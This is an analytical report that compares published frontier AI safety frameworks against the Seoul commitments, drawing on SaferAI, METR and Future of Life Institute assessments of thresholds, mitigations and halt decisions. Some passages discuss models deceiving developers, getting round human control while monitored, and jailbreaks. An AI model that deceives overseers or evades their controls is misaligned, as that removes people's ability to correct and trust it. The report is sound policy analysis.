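On the strict reading, Meta's framework misses item 1d and only partly meets items 1b, 4 and 5. The Midas Project's finding therefore holds, whatever its reasons were. It doesn't depend on the softer "should" items, since items 4 and 5 are both "will" items. Meta describes external experts who help to assess risks, and it mentions contact with academics, civil society and governments when it discusses future updates. It does not explain whether anyone outside the company checks that it follows the framework, and leaving this out does not satisfy paragraph VIII.

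The Center for AI Policy's more generous verdict makes sense if it refers to the central commitment, to identify thresholds for intolerable risk and be open about them. Its main complaint was that Meta's framework covers only misuse, in the form of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and has no scenario in which a model escapes its developer's control. This omission is serious for safety but doesn't breach the pledge, so a critic can raise it and still conclude that Meta kept its word. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post from the week the framework was published, complained instead of "No details on risk assessment". That is a little harsh, since Meta does describe when it tests and what leads to further tests, but it doesn't say what results count as passing or commit to a fixed set of evaluations.

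### The text that replaced it

Meta has since replaced the whole document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. This is the second version and directly follows the February 2025 text, according to its change log. The new framework differs most in its thresholds.

| Level | Main trigger in 2025 | Instruction in 2025 | Main trigger in 2026 | Instruction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
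| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a scenario | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release | No substantial contribution | Deploy |

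The new triggers are clearly better. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in an outcome, so a company can no longer avoid the threshold just because another model would have done as well. Meta also now judges whether an outcome is "net new" by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, which removes most of the advantage of releasing a model after a competitor does. "Uniquely enable" remains only as a second route to the critical level, for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. The glossary still describes uplift studies as using the old control group, which has access to existing AI models, so the problem could return if Meta relied heavily on such studies.

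Item 1b improves the most. For cyberattacks, Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that stays below a 75% success rate in every category remains at the moderate level. If it reaches 75% in any category, it counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it in that setting until Meta has completed harder tests, which include breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarm. An outside evaluator could repeat at least the first stage and reach the same answer.

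Expressing a threshold as a number makes it easier to assess but doesn't make it strict. As an example of its standard for releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, Meta requires safe responses to at least 80% of the prompts in a test set, and to at least 40% when users apply known methods of attack. A model could therefore answer up to 60% of the prompts unsafely under attack and still pass. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the risk is greater. The figures would do well on a check of conformity with the pledge's wording, but rather badly on a check of quality.

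Meta has also filled the gap in item 4. The Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level and decide whether to deploy it, and the officer must ensure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. The framework also adds loss of control as a third area of risk, with four scenarios, which addresses the Center for AI Policy's main complaint.

The halt commitment is harder to judge. The new framework drops the instruction "Stop development", and Meta explains in the change log that all thresholds "now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations". But development at the critical level may continue "only if" safeguards are in place and Meta has validated that they reduce the risk to moderate. If no safeguard suffices, Meta must still stop. The old framework also allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations, so the substance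 changed less than the new labels suggest.

Meta therefore still seems to meet item 3c, though by implication. But its summary table asks only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable, and a company under pressure would presumably prefer that wording to the stricter wording in the main text. A commitment to stop that readers have to infer from a condition is also easier to abandon quietly than an explicit one.

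Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the Future of Life Institute had found in its index that key safety commitments had weakened among the largest AI companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index. It gained one of those places because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the index grades much more than frameworks, so the ranking is little evidence of whether Meta's new text is better. The rise is consistent with the mixed checklist results, in which Meta gained on governance and assessability but softened its most visible promise.

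A strict grader would still count Meta among the companies that have not fulfilled every component. Neither version of its framework names an international agreement in the main text. Meta now promises to report what access external evaluators had, and notes that work on some risks will necessarily involve government officials, but the only reviews of adherence it describes are internal. An all-or-nothing count like The Midas Project's would therefore show no change between 2025 and 2026, even though the newer document is far more detailed.

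Meta's announcement of the changes also falls somewhat short of the pledge, which calls for reasons. The change log lists the new trigger, instructions and areas of risk in detail, and a reader can easily trace most checklist items from one version to the next. But it gives no reason for changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". In the new framework, Meta does promise to justify future updates in the same log.

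## Scoring studies and what they find on risk thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve published frameworks against the same criteria, which makes it possible to see whether one company's gaps are typical. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI did not set out to measure conformity with the Seoul commitments, but some of its criteria are close to items on the checklist.

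### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025. The scheme combines established practice in nuclear power, aviation and banking with newer practice at AI companies. Three of the study's six authors helped write the scheme, so SaferAI is partly measuring companies against its own view of good practice.

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (mitigations and monitoring), and risk governance. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and, for exemplary treatment only, 100%. Frameworks lose points for discretionary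 language, such as saying that the company "may consider" a measure rather than that it will take it.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual judgements. The results contain some inconsistency. For instance, the summary of Meta's framework lists thresholds that are more clearly quantitative among its strengths, but the score table gives Meta 0% for quantitative thresholds.

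SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published. The newer study covers only the frameworks, because a system card may describe something the company did once and does not plan to repeat. This narrower scope matches the strict reading of the pledge.

Stelling and colleagues in effect score how fully and firmly a company has written something down, which is somewhere between conformity and quality. They describe their criteria as testing presence and not quality, but a scale that goes up to "exemplary" measures more than presence.

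### Overall scores

The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored well above G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), and Cohere scored lowest. A composite framework that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, although the study's abstract gives 51%. The difference seems to come from risk analysis, where the study's summary uses OpenAI's score of 28% and its detailed results use the composite's 39%.

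SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. This is an obvious conflict of interest, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The conflict makes little difference to the wider findings, however. Without G42, the median would still be 18%, and the composite, calculated with the published weights, would fall by only about one and a half points. G42's scores on thresholds are also unremarkable.

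The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are a baseline for companies that have since rewritten their frameworks.

### Why a low score is not a finding of non-conformity

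Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and most of it goes beyond what the companies promised at Seoul. The median of 18% therefore does not measure how much of that promise they kept.

A framework that scored 100% both for describing its risk tolerance in words and for describing its capability thresholds in words would probably satisfy item 1a of the checklist completely, but the weights mean those two scores would add only about 4.5 percentage points to its total. An internal audit function, which the Seoul commitments never mention, is worth 2.5 points, slightly more than the capability thresholds. The same is true of open-ended searches for unknown risks and of a culture in which staff can raise concerns.

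The table gives a rough mapping between the checklist and SaferAI's criteria.

| Checklist item | Closest SaferAI criteria | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Thresholds | Risk tolerance in words; capability thresholds in words | SaferAI expects both, for every risk |
| 1b Breach assessable | Capability thresholds in numbers; frequency of testing | The pledge does not require numbers |
| 1c Trusted actors | Public consultation or regulators' guidance on risk tolerance | SaferAI looks for a structured process |
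| 1d International agreements | None | – |
| 1e Explanation of thresholds | Justification that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk tolerable | SaferAI expects a stated level of confidence |
| 1f Examples | Published risk models | A few examples would satisfy the pledge |
| 2 Mitigations | Security measures and safeguards for each threshold | SaferAI also expects advance proof that they suffice |
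| 3a–3c Crossed thresholds | Policy for pausing; rules for release decisions | SaferAI also expects a way to withdraw a released model |
| 4 Governance | Risk owners, a risk officer, reporting to the board | The pledge leaves the choice of bodies to the company |
| 5 Outside involvement | Outside checks of tests, external audit | SaferAI rewards involvement, the pledge only disclosure |

A low score on one of these criteria is therefore a reason to check the framework's text, and only a score of 0% is good evidence that an element is missing. Even a 0% can be misleading, because a framework may lack the structured process SaferAI looks for and still contain the simpler element the company promised.

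### METR's catalogue and the Future of Life Institute's index

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not score policies. It lists nine elements, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights, marks which policies contain each, and quotes the relevant passages. This is much closer to a conformity check than scoring is, although METR chose the elements from what companies had already written rather than from the Seoul commitments.

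The Future of Life Institute took a third approach in its 2026 index. Seven outside experts read files of evidence on nine companies and gave letter grades in six domains. They graded only the domains they knew and applied no fixed weights to the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

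These grades are not independent of SaferAI's scores, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the domain and drew on its evidence, though it left the grading to the panel. The grades also reflect more than published text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, yet both got a D-, just below xAI, which has one. The institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. The index has an indicator for adherence to the Seoul commitments, but it counts toward a separate domain, information sharing, rather than the framework grade.

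Both rankings put the five companies they share in the same order, except that SaferAI places Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, puts Google DeepMind well ahead, at 20% to Meta's 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study covers. Other assessments give credit for safety research and system cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show. SaferAI looks only at commitments in the framework, and Meta's first framework was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. Part of the difference from the 2026 index may also come from timing, since Meta and Anthropic replaced their frameworks between the two assessments.

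An overall ranking is of little use for finding out what the frameworks contain. METR's catalogue is the better guide to whether a framework contains an element, and SaferAI's scores on single criteria are the better guide to how much of it the framework contains.

### How many frameworks contain thresholds

METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The table compares that with three of SaferAI's criterion scores.

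| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Thresholds in words | Thresholds in numbers | Risk tolerance in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | Yes | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | Yes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | Yes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | Yes | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 25% | 10% | 25% |
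| xAI | Yes | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Cohere | No | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | No | 10% | 0% | 10% |

For thresholds stated in words, SaferAI gives at least 25% to every framework in which METR finds capability thresholds, and 10% to the other three. On this criterion, about 25% therefore seems to be the lowest score for a framework that has such thresholds.

Those nine companies are 45% of all signatories. All three frameworks that predate Seoul have thresholds, compared with six of the nine that came after it. It is a little odd that the only frameworks without thresholds came after a pledge whose central request was for them.

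Nine may be a slight undercount, because the pledge lets companies define thresholds by something other than capabilities. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, and METR records that both NVIDIA and Naver state conditions under which they would halt some work. A halting condition is a kind of limit, even if the company never describes a capability. Cohere also grades harms by likelihood and severity, but METR finds no halting condition in its framework, so its grades don't mark a point at which a risk becomes intolerable. A lenient count for item 1a would therefore be eleven, with Cohere the only publisher that clearly fails to meet it.

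A framework may also set thresholds for some risks but not others. METR lists biological or chemical weapons as a covered threat for every company except Cohere, but automated AI research for only six. Even a covered threat may have no threshold. Anthropic's version 2.2 policy names cyber operations as a concern, but a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute finds thresholds in it only for AI research and for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In the first half of 2026, according to the institute's latest index, Anthropic's Mythos system identified thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The missing cyber threshold did not breach the pledge, but it shows that a framework can conform and still lack a threshold for the first risk to arise.

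Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for justifying their omission of some risks. Cohere says it excludes autonomy and some weapons risks because studies of them are immature, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it does not say what would lead it to include them.

### Whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed a threshold

Item 1b, that a breach should be assessable, is harder to meet. The best score for thresholds in words is 50%, and eight of the twelve frameworks score 10% or less for thresholds in numbers. The problem is mostly how the thresholds are worded. Some of the lost marks don't bear on the pledge. For example, SaferAI marks Amazon down for having one threshold per risk, with no gradation between high and critical, but a single clear threshold would be enough for item 1b.

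The excerpts in METR's catalogue allow a direct comparison of thresholds for biological and other CBRN weapons.

| Company and level | Who the model helps | How much it helps | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |
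| Microsoft, High | An expert with a PhD, or someone with a science degree | "meaningful uplift" | None |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | A moderately resourced state programme | "substantially uplift" | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | Enables them to develop a weapon | None |
| Magic | A non-expert | Lets them make "a viable pandemic agent" | None needed |

Most of these companies specify who the model would be helping but define only vaguely how much help is too much. "Meaningful uplift" (uplift being the extra ability a person gains from using the model) could describe a 10% improvement in a laboratory exercise or a fivefold one. Two competent evaluators could both read the framework correctly and still disagree about whether the same trial showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

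The baseline matters almost as much, as Meta's "uniquely enable" test showed. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that competitors' releases can't change. If a definition has no baseline, the company can choose one after seeing the results.

Magic's wording is the clearest of the six, since a non-expert either can or can't make a viable pandemic agent. But Magic calls its levels illustrative, and nobody can test that directly, so evaluators have to use substitutes such as question sets, harmless laboratory tasks and trials with novices. A threshold is assessable in practice when its wording is linked to those tests, so that a reader knows which result would count as crossing it. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute finds no clear link of this kind for Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies with the highest overall scores. Both have only partly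 met item 1b of the pledge.

#### Thresholds with numbers

A few companies do use numbers. OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This is far more definite than "meaningful uplift", since OpenAI can look up how long the earlier step took, though deciding what counts as a generation still takes judgement. The larger problem is that nobody could confirm a breach until research had run at five times the old speed for several months. An evaluator could assess this threshold, but perhaps too late for the result to be much use.

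xAI takes a different route. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 sets a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, using an internal test that it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For loss of control, the model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty. Anyone with access to the tests could check both limits in an afternoon or so.

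The biology limit measures what the model will answer, so it tests safeguards rather than capability. A model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen could pass by refusing to, but someone who stole its weights could remove the refusals. A model that lied on 49% of the MASK questions would be within the limit for loss of control. The institute adds that xAI doesn't tie either number to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard.

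This probably explains why Stelling and colleagues give xAI only 10% for quantitative thresholds. They also give it 0% for quantitative safeguard targets and state that no company specifies one, giving a refusal rate above 99% as an example. The 0% seems too harsh, since xAI's limit of answering fewer than one restricted question in 20 is a refusal target of about 95%, though a weak one. For item 1b, xAI arguably does better than its score suggests, since the weakness of its limits should be judged under quality.

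### Risk tolerance

A capability threshold marks the point where a company has to act. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk it would accept after acting, and without it a reader can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place. The study's example of a complete statement is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. All twelve companies score 0% for stating their tolerance this way, as a severity multiplied by a probability. The best score on the weaker standard of attaching a probability to a described scenario is 10%.

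Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid. Meta gets the highest score, 75%, for the catastrophic outcomes in its 2025 framework. Others give widely different figures for severity. xAI's policy on misuse refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

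Both figures only define which events are bad enough to count, and neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept. xAI's figure is at least ten times lower, but that doesn't show that xAI is stricter. A company that accepted a one in ten chance of a hundred deaths would be accepting a larger expected loss than one that accepted a one in a million chance of several thousand. xAI also doesn't explain how its limit of one answer in 20 relates to the hundred deaths, so readers can't tell whether a model that passes the test is likely to stay below that level of harm. Nor does xAI state what level of risk it would tolerate for loss of control.

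Google DeepMind is more open about not setting risk criteria for misalignment. Its framework has two levels for misalignment, based on how well a model could reason about getting round human control. The company calls these levels exploratory and writes, "We do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". On a strict reading, they aren't thresholds in the sense of paragraph II, because they don't mark any risk as intolerable. Google DeepMind still meets item 1a through its misuse thresholds, and at the time it was the only company to cover all four of the risk areas SaferAI looks for. It would be a pity if its candour counted against it, since a company that leaves misalignment out altogether gives critics less to quote. The 10% it gets for tolerance is fairer as a judgement of its misuse thresholds, which refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the risk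 or the harm.

Some companies also let their risk tolerance depend on their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both included clauses in their 2025 frameworks that let them judge their safeguards by how much risk the company adds to what competitors already cause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, and this argument has some merit. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the tolerance for all of them. An outsider also can't assess a breach without knowing what the company believes about its competitors' models and safeguards. Such a clause doesn't clearly violate item 1a, but it makes item 1b harder to satisfy.

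### How companies chose their thresholds

SaferAI finds almost no outside input (item 1c) or explanation of thresholds (item 1e) in how the companies set their risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve companies get 0% for seeking guidance from regulators or the public on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind gets 10% for referring to high-quality research and information from industry forums. All twelve get 0% for justifying any departure from the risk levels other industries accept.

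Those zeros overstate the gap on item 1c, because SaferAI was looking for a structured consultation process. Meta's first framework reports outside input and meets the item on that basis. G42 names outside collaborators who helped it refine its choice of risks, and Magic promises expert input on its tests for dangerous capabilities. This outside help concerns related questions, such as which risks to cover and how to test for them. The frameworks contain almost nothing about outside input on how much risk is acceptable, which is the question on which governments have the best claim to be heard.

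The explanations are somewhat better. Google DeepMind describes a general method of tracing the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for them. It also gets the highest score, 50%, for arguing that its thresholds and safeguards fit together, because it gives reasons for the security level it attaches to each threshold. OpenAI develops a threat model for each risk, and an internal advisory group approves it. Neither company shows how its method led to the specific thresholds it set.

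According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. It keeps a more detailed list of worrying capabilities and shares it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. This is a sensible precaution for weapons, and the recipients are the kind of trusted actor the pledge refers to. But the public sees only the abstract wording, and a private list of capabilities doesn't explain why the threshold is set where it is.

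### Whether the science supports anything better

Companies can reasonably defend much of this by saying that nobody yet knows how to quantify these risks well. Microsoft writes that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". Even Stelling and colleagues' composite framework gets only 39% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance. They suggest that companies have not adopted mature governance practices that they could borrow from banks or airlines, whereas the methods needed for risk analysis might not exist yet.

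The defence is a convincing reply to the demand for probabilities. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a yearly rate, so a company that published "0.1%" today would mostly be guessing. The signatories also never promised such a figure, so its absence from all twelve frameworks doesn't breach the Seoul commitments.

The defence is much weaker for item 1b. To assess whether a model has breached a threshold, a company needs a definition with a baseline and a statement of which tests it will use and which results would decide the question. It doesn't need a probability or even a number. OpenAI defined a baseline in 2025, and Meta's 2026 framework names both a test and a result for cyberattacks. If some companies can do this for some risks, the limits of the science can't be the whole reason why others write only "meaningful uplift".

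If a threshold was never definite, outsiders cannot tell when the company begins to interpret it more generously. There is still a reasonable argument against fixing a test in advance. A company may find a year later that the test is too easy or measures the wrong thing, and xAI's limits show that a precise number can have little to do with the danger. According to the institute's comparison, Anthropic preferred the flexibility of making a case for each model to tests that its board had approved in advance. But the pledge explicitly allows a company to replace a bad test and publish its reasons.

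It is also hard to tell from the scores alone whether companies can't be more precise or choose not to be because a measurable limit would expose them to criticism and perhaps to lawsuits. Both explanations predict the same vague text, but the scores on process help to separate them. Asking a government how much risk is acceptable, or writing a page on how the company chose its threshold, requires no new science. If immature methods were the main obstacle, companies should do noticeably better on these points than on giving numbers, but they do worse.

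The Future of Life Institute's index suggests that little had changed by mid-2026. It recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The advice to Meta is a little puzzling, given the company's new test for cyberattacks, though the panel may have been thinking of the other risks. The index also criticized xAI for having no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

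## What the texts say on mitigations and on crossed thresholds

Most published frameworks cover both mitigations (paragraph III of the Seoul commitments) and crossed thresholds (paragraph IV) at least briefly. METR finds safeguards for deployed models in all twelve frameworks and security for model weights in all but Naver's. Paragraph III calls for both safety and security measures, so Naver meets only half of it.

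### Three levels of detail

A company can describe its mitigations at three levels of detail. It can name a measure, such as encrypting model weights. It can set a standard that its measures must meet once a model crosses a threshold, for example that criminal groups could not steal the weights. Or it can show that its measures meet that standard. Stelling and colleagues score each level separately for three kinds of mitigation. The table gives the best score among the twelve frameworks and the median, calculated from the individual company scores.

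| Kind of mitigation | Measures defined | Standard for each threshold, in words | Evidence that the measures suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Median 38%, best 90% | Median 50%, best 90% | Median 10%, best 50% |
| Safeguards against misuse | Median 25%, best 50% | Median 38%, best 75% | Median 18%, best 25% |
| Measures against loss of control | Median 10%, best 25% (plans only) | Median 0%, best 50% | Median 0%, best 50% |

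For both security and misuse, companies do worst on evidence. The Seoul commitments do not require frameworks to include that evidence, so omitting it weakens a framework but does not breach the commitments.

### Security of model weights

Amazon gets the highest combined score for security measures, 74%. Its framework describes them over nearly three pages and names the encryption standard and the certified service that manages the keys. Amazon also uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified) to check some of its measures, which is why it scores 50% for evidence in the table.

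However, METR quotes Amazon describing these measures as its current practices, so they already protect models that have not crossed any threshold. A reader learns much more about how Amazon guards its weights now than about what it would add for a more dangerous model.

Google DeepMind does the reverse. It assigns each capability threshold a security level from a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation: level 2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that automates that research. It says little about the security measures and expects them to change substantially. This is defensible because attackers adapt, and a standard can stay valid for longer than a list of tools.

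G42 scores highest for its standards, at 90%, which seems generous. Its level 2 should make theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups. Levels 3 and 4 should both withstand concerted attempts backed by a state, and the wording METR quotes makes it hard to tell what protection level 4 adds to level 3. SaferAI also helped write this framework, which is another reason not to rely on the score.

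xAI and Naver both get 0% for security measures, but for different reasons. Naver describes none. xAI claims that its security is good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, but doesn't explain how. That is a standard with no measures behind it, so an outsider has no way to check it. xAI could appeal to the pledge's exception for details that would increase risk, but Amazon's three pages suggest that a company can publish far more than one sentence without giving thieves much help.

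Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies describe security more precisely than safeguards against misuse because they can borrow established practice from cybersecurity. The difference is large among the leading companies, whose best combined score is 74% for security and 40% for misuse. It is much smaller for the typical company, with medians of about 28% for security and 25% for misuse, so most companies have not borrowed much.

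### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the top score of 40% for safeguards against misuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework groups its safeguards into numbered standards. It describes the measures for ASL-2 in detail, but for the next standard, ASL-3, it mostly gives the results the measures must achieve. For example, testers must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had not yet defined the deployment standard for ASL-4.

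OpenAI sets three goals for its safeguards: resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), detect harmful use, and restrict some capabilities to vetted users. It gets 75% for these goals, the highest score for tying misuse safeguards to thresholds. But it lists the measures themselves only as "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind lists measures it "may include".

According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere all name measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs, but don't specify which apply at which capability level. If a company already uses every measure it lists, crossing a threshold might not change what it does.

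No framework shows that its misuse safeguards meet its thresholds. SaferAI gives six companies 25% for evidence, mostly because they promise to test their safeguards later. Amazon and Microsoft say they will test a model again with the safeguards switched on, and Anthropic says it will try to break its own safeguards. SaferAI wants companies to show in advance that their safeguards will be sufficient, for example through experiments showing that a certain amount of training would make a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks.

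That is a lot to ask of a standing policy, because a company can't test safeguards on a model it hasn't trained, and results from an older model may not apply to a new one. The company can reasonably reply that the evidence belongs in a safety case for each model, but it could publish in advance what result would count as good enough. OpenAI comes close, since its process requires a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold". But it scores only 10% for safeguard standards expressed in numbers, and no company scores higher.

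### Measures against loss of control

Measures against loss of control address harm caused by the model's own actions rather than by users. The median score for them is 6%, and OpenAI has the highest, 30%. A misuse safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions does little against a model that works around its supervisors, so companies need other methods, which few of them describe.

Anthropic plans to develop an "affirmative case" that a model is safe but doesn't describe how it will do so. Google DeepMind writes that it is researching approaches for models that could undermine human control even while people monitor their outputs. OpenAI lists five properties that would make a misaligned model acceptable, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but the list doesn't cover how OpenAI would make a model with these properties.

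xAI does name something concrete. METR quotes its framework as saying that xAI trains its models to be honest and also instructs them, through the standing text that precedes each conversation, not to deceive users. This instruction may well reduce ordinary dishonesty. But a model that is inclined to deceive its developer could ignore it, so the measure is least reliable where xAI would need it most. SaferAI gives xAI 0% here.

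Most of these low scores do not indicate a breach of the pledge. Under paragraph III, as Computer Weekly paraphrases it, mitigations are meant to ensure that companies do not breach their thresholds, so a company with no threshold for loss of control has no specific mitigation to describe. As a result, a company that ignores the risk conforms more easily than one that sets a threshold and admits it doesn't yet know how to respond.

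### Promises to develop mitigations later

Several companies put off specifying their strongest mitigations. Microsoft writes that security practices need further work before they can protect models at its critical level, and lists what the requirements "will likely include". OpenAI's 2025 framework states that the company had no model at the critical level at the time, and OpenAI expected to update the document before reaching that level. Magic gives two examples of safeguards and promises a full set later.

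Such promises can still satisfy paragraph III, which requires companies to explain how mitigations "will be identified and implemented". This wording refers to a future process, so companies don't need a finished list. OpenAI's process fits it well, because the company works out how a deployment could lead to severe harm, finds safeguards for each route, and decides how to measure whether they work.

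Magic meets the requirement in less detail. Its promise takes effect at a definite point, when a model solves more than 50% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability. Magic must then add its full set of evaluations and planned mitigations to the policy before substantial further development or a public release. By contrast, a company that writes only that it is researching approaches has not explained how it will identify a mitigation or when it will implement one, so it should not get credit for that risk.

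Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be sensible but object that outsiders can't judge whether a company is prepared for a risk until the risk has arrived. A company that delays may also choose its safeguards when it has a finished model it wants to sell. But a list of safeguards from 2025 could soon be out of date, and a company that followed it faithfully might be less safe than one that improvised.

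A company can meet both concerns by setting the standard early and leaving the choice of measures open. Google DeepMind's security levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 test for misuse both do this. Anthropic had not set a standard for deployment at ASL-4, which is a more serious omission than not listing the measures.

### From detection to a decision

Paragraph IV implies a sequence in which the company detects that a model has crossed a threshold, someone decides what to do, the company adds mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and it halts if it can't get the risk low enough.

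#### Detection

METR finds commitments on when or how often to test models in nine of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's is the most complete. Anthropic considers a new comprehensive assessment once a model has four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last model it fully assessed, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

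SaferAI gives OpenAI 0% for how often it tests its models but 90% for how hard it tries to draw out their full abilities. OpenAI tests when a new or changed deployment could plausibly reach a threshold, not at fixed intervals. That seems adequate for new models, but it may miss a released model that becomes more dangerous because users have found better ways to run it. OpenAI does warn that any single test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

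G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitively below that threshold. This saves effort for a company behind the frontier, but the presumption is only as reliable as the benchmarks and the other organisation's tests.

#### Decision

Companies describe their decision procedures more fully than almost anything else this part of the pledge covers. The table compares SaferAI's scores for go/no-go procedures (who decides whether a model may proceed, and on what basis) with its scores for commitments to halt. It also shows where METR finds conditions for halting.

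| Company | Go/no-go procedure | Halt commitment | Halting deployment (METR) | Halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 75% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 75% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 25% | No | Yes |
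| Magic | 50% | 25% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 50% | 10% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 10% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | No | No |

Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for their go/no-go procedures. Only four score that high for their halt commitments, and the other eight score 25% or less. xAI is the only company that scores higher for its halt commitments than for its go/no-go procedures.

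Companies are therefore more willing to specify who decides than what must happen after a bad result. This is probably because naming a decision-maker commits a company to very little, while a firm promise to halt could one day force it to give up a product.

#### Added mitigation and remaining risk

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gives the clearest steps for a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards the company can't put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If interim measures don't work, Anthropic withdraws the model from use and replaces it with a less capable one. If the problem is security, Anthropic deletes the weights.

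Under item 3b, a company will continue only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Microsoft comes closest to this wording, because its mitigations must keep a model at medium risk, the highest level Microsoft can release under its ordinary programme. Amazon tests a model again after adding safeguards and won't deploy it if the safeguards fail.

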